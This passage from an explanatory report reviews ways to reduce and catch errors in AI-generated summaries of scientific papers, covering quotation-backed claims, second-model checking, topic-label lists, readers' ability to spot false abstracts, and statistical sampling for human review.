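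Wan and colleagues found that splitting papers and merging the results made summaries less faithful. This doesn't necessarily conflict with what Ting and colleagues found, because they were trying to improve coverage, which can rise while faithfulness falls. They also chose their method based on experience during development and kept it for consistency as models improved, so their choice is weak evidence about what a 2026 model needs.

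The chunks increased the number of tokens severalfold. The summaries cost more than $50,000 in model fees, or about 12 cents per paper, not counting text extraction. The older of the two extraction tools took about a minute per paper on a graphics processor, or roughly 6,000 processor-hours for more than 350,000 papers.

### Fields for limitations and sample size

A prompt can address omissions by listing fixed fields that the model has to fill in, such as sample size, comparison group, harms and limitations. In Zorcic and colleagues' newsletter test, naming the items nearly doubled the share of trial summaries with a correct sample size. The list adds a few words to the prompt and makes the summary slightly longer.

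Dividing a summary into fields helps only with the items that have a field. Ting and colleagues organized their summaries under background, motivation, methodology, results, interpretation and implication. A summary of the nurse study could fill all six sections and still omit the fact that a third of the nurses dropped out.

A limitations field should also separate weaknesses the authors report from those the model infers. Otherwise, a model can fill the field with a standard caveat, as GPT-5 did in some of its bibliography entries.

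### Repeating sentences in the prompt

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, the December 2025 pilot study on yeast papers, tested whether repeating part of the abstract in the prompt would keep summaries closer to it. Six open models each summarized eight abstracts with seven prompts, which gave 336 summaries. In some prompts, a program repeated the one or two sentences closest in meaning to the words "result", "method" and "conclusion", and in others it repeated one or two sentences chosen at random from the rest of the abstract. The table shows the average of six measures of similarity to the abstract.

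| Prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| "Summarise:" and the abstract | 0.545 |
| Request for a concise abstract | 0.505 |
| Request for five named sections | 0.576 |
| One key sentence repeated | 0.594 |
| Two key sentences repeated | 0.632 |
| One random sentence repeated | 0.646 |
| Two random sentences repeated | 0.680 |

Repeating sentences significantly increased word overlap with the abstract, and repeating random sentences increased it most. The five named sections made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that prompts can affect hallucinations, but nobody read the summaries to look for errors.

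Closer overlap doesn't show that the summaries contained fewer invented claims. ROUGE, as used in the pilot study, measures how much of the abstract's wording reappears in the summary. A summary that copied the nurse study's abstract in full and added "Melatonin has no side effects" would still get a perfect score.

The models could also copy nearly all of any abstract, since they could write up to 300 tokens and the longest abstract had about 304. Repeating random sentences helped more than repeating key ones, which is another reason for doubt. If repetition worked by directing the model to the main findings, the key sentences should have helped more. The repeated text may instead have led the models to copy more or write longer summaries.

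Two other cheap changes, a lower temperature and an instruction to be accurate, had conflicting effects in the tests on overstated results.

### Requiring a quotation for each claim

A service can require the model to attach a word-for-word quotation from the source to every claim. An ordinary program can then search the source for each quotation, which quickly catches almost any made-up one. This should make wholly invented findings harder to produce. For example, a model claiming that poetry boosts memory by 27% would have no sentence about memory to quote from Illingworth's paper.

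But a genuine quotation may support only part of a claim. Suppose a summary of the nurse study states that melatonin "helps night-shift nurses fall asleep faster and has no side effects", and quotes the sentence about falling asleep 12 minutes sooner. The quotation is real and relevant, but it doesn't mention side effects. A checker who looked only at relevance would pass this claim, so *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) scores relevance and support separately.

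*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Fourteen models answered 222 questions from sections of four clinical guidelines and attached a quotation to each claim. A program checked that the quotations were genuine, allowing for small formatting differences. An LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then decided whether each claim's quotations supported every part of it. On a sample of 70 claims, the judge agreed closely with two of the researchers (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81).

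The table shows six of the models. Each figure is a share of that model's claims. For the last column, the judge searched the rest of the text the model had read for evidence missing from the quotation.

| Model | Genuine quotation attached | Fully supported by the quotation | Fully supported after the wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
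| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most of the unsupported material was extra detail. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about low-dose aspirin, "started from 12 weeks' gestation", to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12 weeks. In 40 of its claims, Opus 5 made a recommendation sound stronger than the quotation did, for example by turning "should" into "must". Other models did this too. Quotations very rarely contradicted the claims.

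The wider search found support for most of the claims that their quotations didn't support, so the models had usually quoted too little rather than invented something. A reader who sees only the claim and the quotation can't tell which happened. Longer claims were fully supported less often, but length didn't explain the whole gap between the Claude models and GPT-5.4. Telling the models that quotations must support every point of the claim helped most of them to some degree but didn't close the gap.

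Zhang and colleagues wrote their questions so that the guidelines would contain the answers, a setup they describe as close to a best case. Research papers may be harder to quote from, because the support for one claim can be spread across a table, its caption and the methods section.

Quotations also do nothing about omissions. And if an abstract exaggerates, a quotation from it will support the exaggeration.

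### Checking claims with a second model

In a verify-and-revise system, one model writes a summary, another checks each claim against the source for inventions and distortions, and a final step rewrites or removes the claims that fail. Checking each claim separately seems to matter, based on George and Stuhlmüller's test of self-correction.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) shows that an AI checker can be unreliable. GPT-5.4 answered questions about heart disease, and GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, checked the claims against passages from guidelines. The researchers reviewed all 606 claims that the checker had rejected, and a clinical expert confirmed each one they classed as a true hallucination. Only 45% to 51% of the rejected claims were hallucinations, depending on how the system retrieved passages, so about half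 of the revisions prompted by these rejections would have altered claims that weren't hallucinated.

The checker also missed many errors. One run caught 36% to 41% of the true hallucinations, and three runs combined caught 71% to 80%. Combining three runs costs about three times as much and keeps the false alarms from every run.

The expert then reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the checker's verdicts. Based on this review, an estimated 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). The researchers conclude that checking reduced hallucinated content roughly tenfold. But a single run caught about 40% of this content, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold reduction, so the recall figures seem a safer guide to how much one pass can catch.

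Rechecking rejected claims can reduce false alarms. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which tests AI-written papers against the originals, GPT-5.4 labels claims as supported, neutral or contradictory. A coding agent then rechecks every claim labeled contradictory against the original paper's source files, code, figures and tables, and can overturn the verdict. It doesn't recheck accepted claims, so errors that GPT-5.4 missed remain.

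Another approach is to limit the damage from false alarms. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) has several different models vote on each claim and rewrites only those with enough evidence of a contradiction, changing as little as possible. In summaries of scientific papers, this rule could miss claims that the paper neither supports nor contradicts. The nurse study, for example, doesn't discuss side effects, so the system could leave the claim "no side effects" unchanged. The system also checks at most ten claims per summary, which is enough for most news summaries but might not be for a detailed digest of a paper.

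Tests of revision should include drafts that were already correct. *AgenticSum* (2026), which revises summaries of clinical notes, showed raters each note with a draft and a revised summary and asked them to pick the one with more unsupported content. Every draft they saw contained some hallucinated content, so the test can show whether revision removes errors, but not how often it makes a correct summary worse.

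### A label list with a route for new topics

For topic labels, the most useful remedy is probably a maintained list that can grow. Ting and colleagues built one by having models freely label each paper with about ten concepts, then using software to group similar concepts into 10,000 clusters, each with a single name and description. The team read all 10,000 and removed one, which had come from garbled PDF text. The median remaining concept covers 223 papers, compared with 28 for keywords chosen by the papers' own authors, even after the team had removed the rarest keywords.

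People can feasibly read 10,000 entries but not 3.8 million assignments of concepts to papers, so the review can find bad labels but can't show whether labels are assigned to the right papers. The researchers warn users to be careful for this reason. Because they fixed the number of clusters in advance, a new subject with only a few papers would probably end up in the nearest existing cluster.

To handle new topics, the model could be given the closest labels on the list, with their definitions, and pick one if it fits. If none fits, it would return "no match" with a proposed name, a one-sentence definition and the nearest existing label. A curator would regularly review these proposals. After thirty proposals for "night work", the curator might make the term a synonym of "shift work", but thirty for a new sleep drug could justify a new label. The curator would then have older papers checked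 against the new label and save a dated copy of the list, so that users can tell a real trend from a change in the vocabulary.

Nobody appears to have tested this whole procedure on scientific papers, but there is evidence for parts of it. Bagal and colleagues found that looking up stored labels made themes much more consistent. In Born and colleagues' test, choosing from retrieved codes nearly eliminated nonexistent codes, but incorrect codes remained.

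### Whether readers notice errors

A service might hope readers will catch the remaining errors. Akpinar and colleagues showed abstracts of machine learning papers to 69 people with relevant training, most of whom had or were working toward a doctorate. The original authors had written some of the abstracts, Llama 3.1 8B had written others, and the rest were human abstracts that the model had edited. About half of the participants had to guess which kind they were reading.

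Participants guessed right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), about what chance would give. They recognized only three of the 33 abstracts written entirely by the model. One participant credited a model-written abstract to "a well educated researcher". *Confidence without consensus?*, a paper on urology abstracts, describes earlier studies whose results ranged from near-total failure to reasonable accuracy.

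The other participants were told who or what had written each abstract. Their trust in the model-written abstracts averaged 0.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.51 among participants who had to guess. A label such as "AI-generated" may therefore do little to make readers more careful, though the sample is small.

Akpinar and colleagues didn't test whether readers noticed errors, which is a different skill from recognizing a model's writing. In a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* study that did test this, 20 emergency physicians and trauma surgeons at four German hospitals each read four abstracts written by GPT-5 (Yesil, 2026, *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*). Half of the abstracts contained deliberately false claims with plausible explanations.

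The doctors would have acted on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts (78%) and 23 of the 40 false ones (58%). They rated the two kinds about equally for accuracy (3.15 and 2.88, not a significant difference). Their decisions to act were related to their ratings of accuracy, precision and structure, but not to their ratings of grammar. This weakens Yesil's explanation, which blames polished prose.

The gap between 78% and 58% may mean the doctors had some ability to tell the abstracts apart, but with only 80 ratings it could be due to chance. The researchers also designed the false claims to be convincing, so accidental errors may be easier to notice. But the doctors apparently had only their own knowledge to check the claims against, like anyone who reads a summary instead of the paper.

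Training people to use AI may not be enough to make them catch its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. Those whose version of GPT-4o gave advice with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose version gave error-free advice. The trial involved advice about patients, not summaries of papers, but readers of summaries also have to notice errors in fluent text.

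### Checking by hand

A human checker needs the full paper as well as the summary. The checker can first compare the main result, the group it applies to and every number in the two texts, then read the paper's discussion for limitations that the summary leaves out.

Experts don't always agree about what counts as supported. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research, reported a kappa of only 0.43 for agreement among three human experts. Agreement between the panel of experts and a panel of five LLMs was higher, at 0.67. Two checkers who discuss their disagreements should therefore be more dependable than one.

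Checking also takes time and attention. Jialin Liu warns that verifying AI output can distract doctors from their own clinical reasoning. The doctors in Fang and colleagues' study needed more than four and a half minutes per sentence to check summaries. The astrophysics summaries cost 12 cents each to produce, but checking one sentence from each at that pace would take about 31,000 hours.

Large collections therefore need random samples. Suppose a checker picks 300 items at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible:

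$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If a checker finds no errors in a random sample of 300 items, they can be 95% confident that the overall error rate is below about 1%. For a sample with no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items, so a sample of 100 gives a limit of about 3%. One error among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

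This limit applies only to the kinds of error that the checker can detect. If the checker notices only half of the errors, the limit doubles to 2%. A checker who compares summaries with abstracts will not find limitations that appear only in the full text, however large the sample. Similarly, a check of 300 assigned labels can find wrong labels but not missing ones.

The error rate also depends on whether each item is a single claim or a whole summary. If the 300 items are claims and each summary has eight, an error rate of 1% per claim could mean that nearly 8% of the summaries contain an error. The claims should come from many different summaries, because one badly parsed PDF can cause several errors at once.

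Checking 300 sentences would take about 23 hours, or roughly three working days, at the pace of the doctors in Fang and colleagues' study. The result applies only to the model, prompt and parser that produced the sample, so a service needs a new sample whenever it changes any of them.
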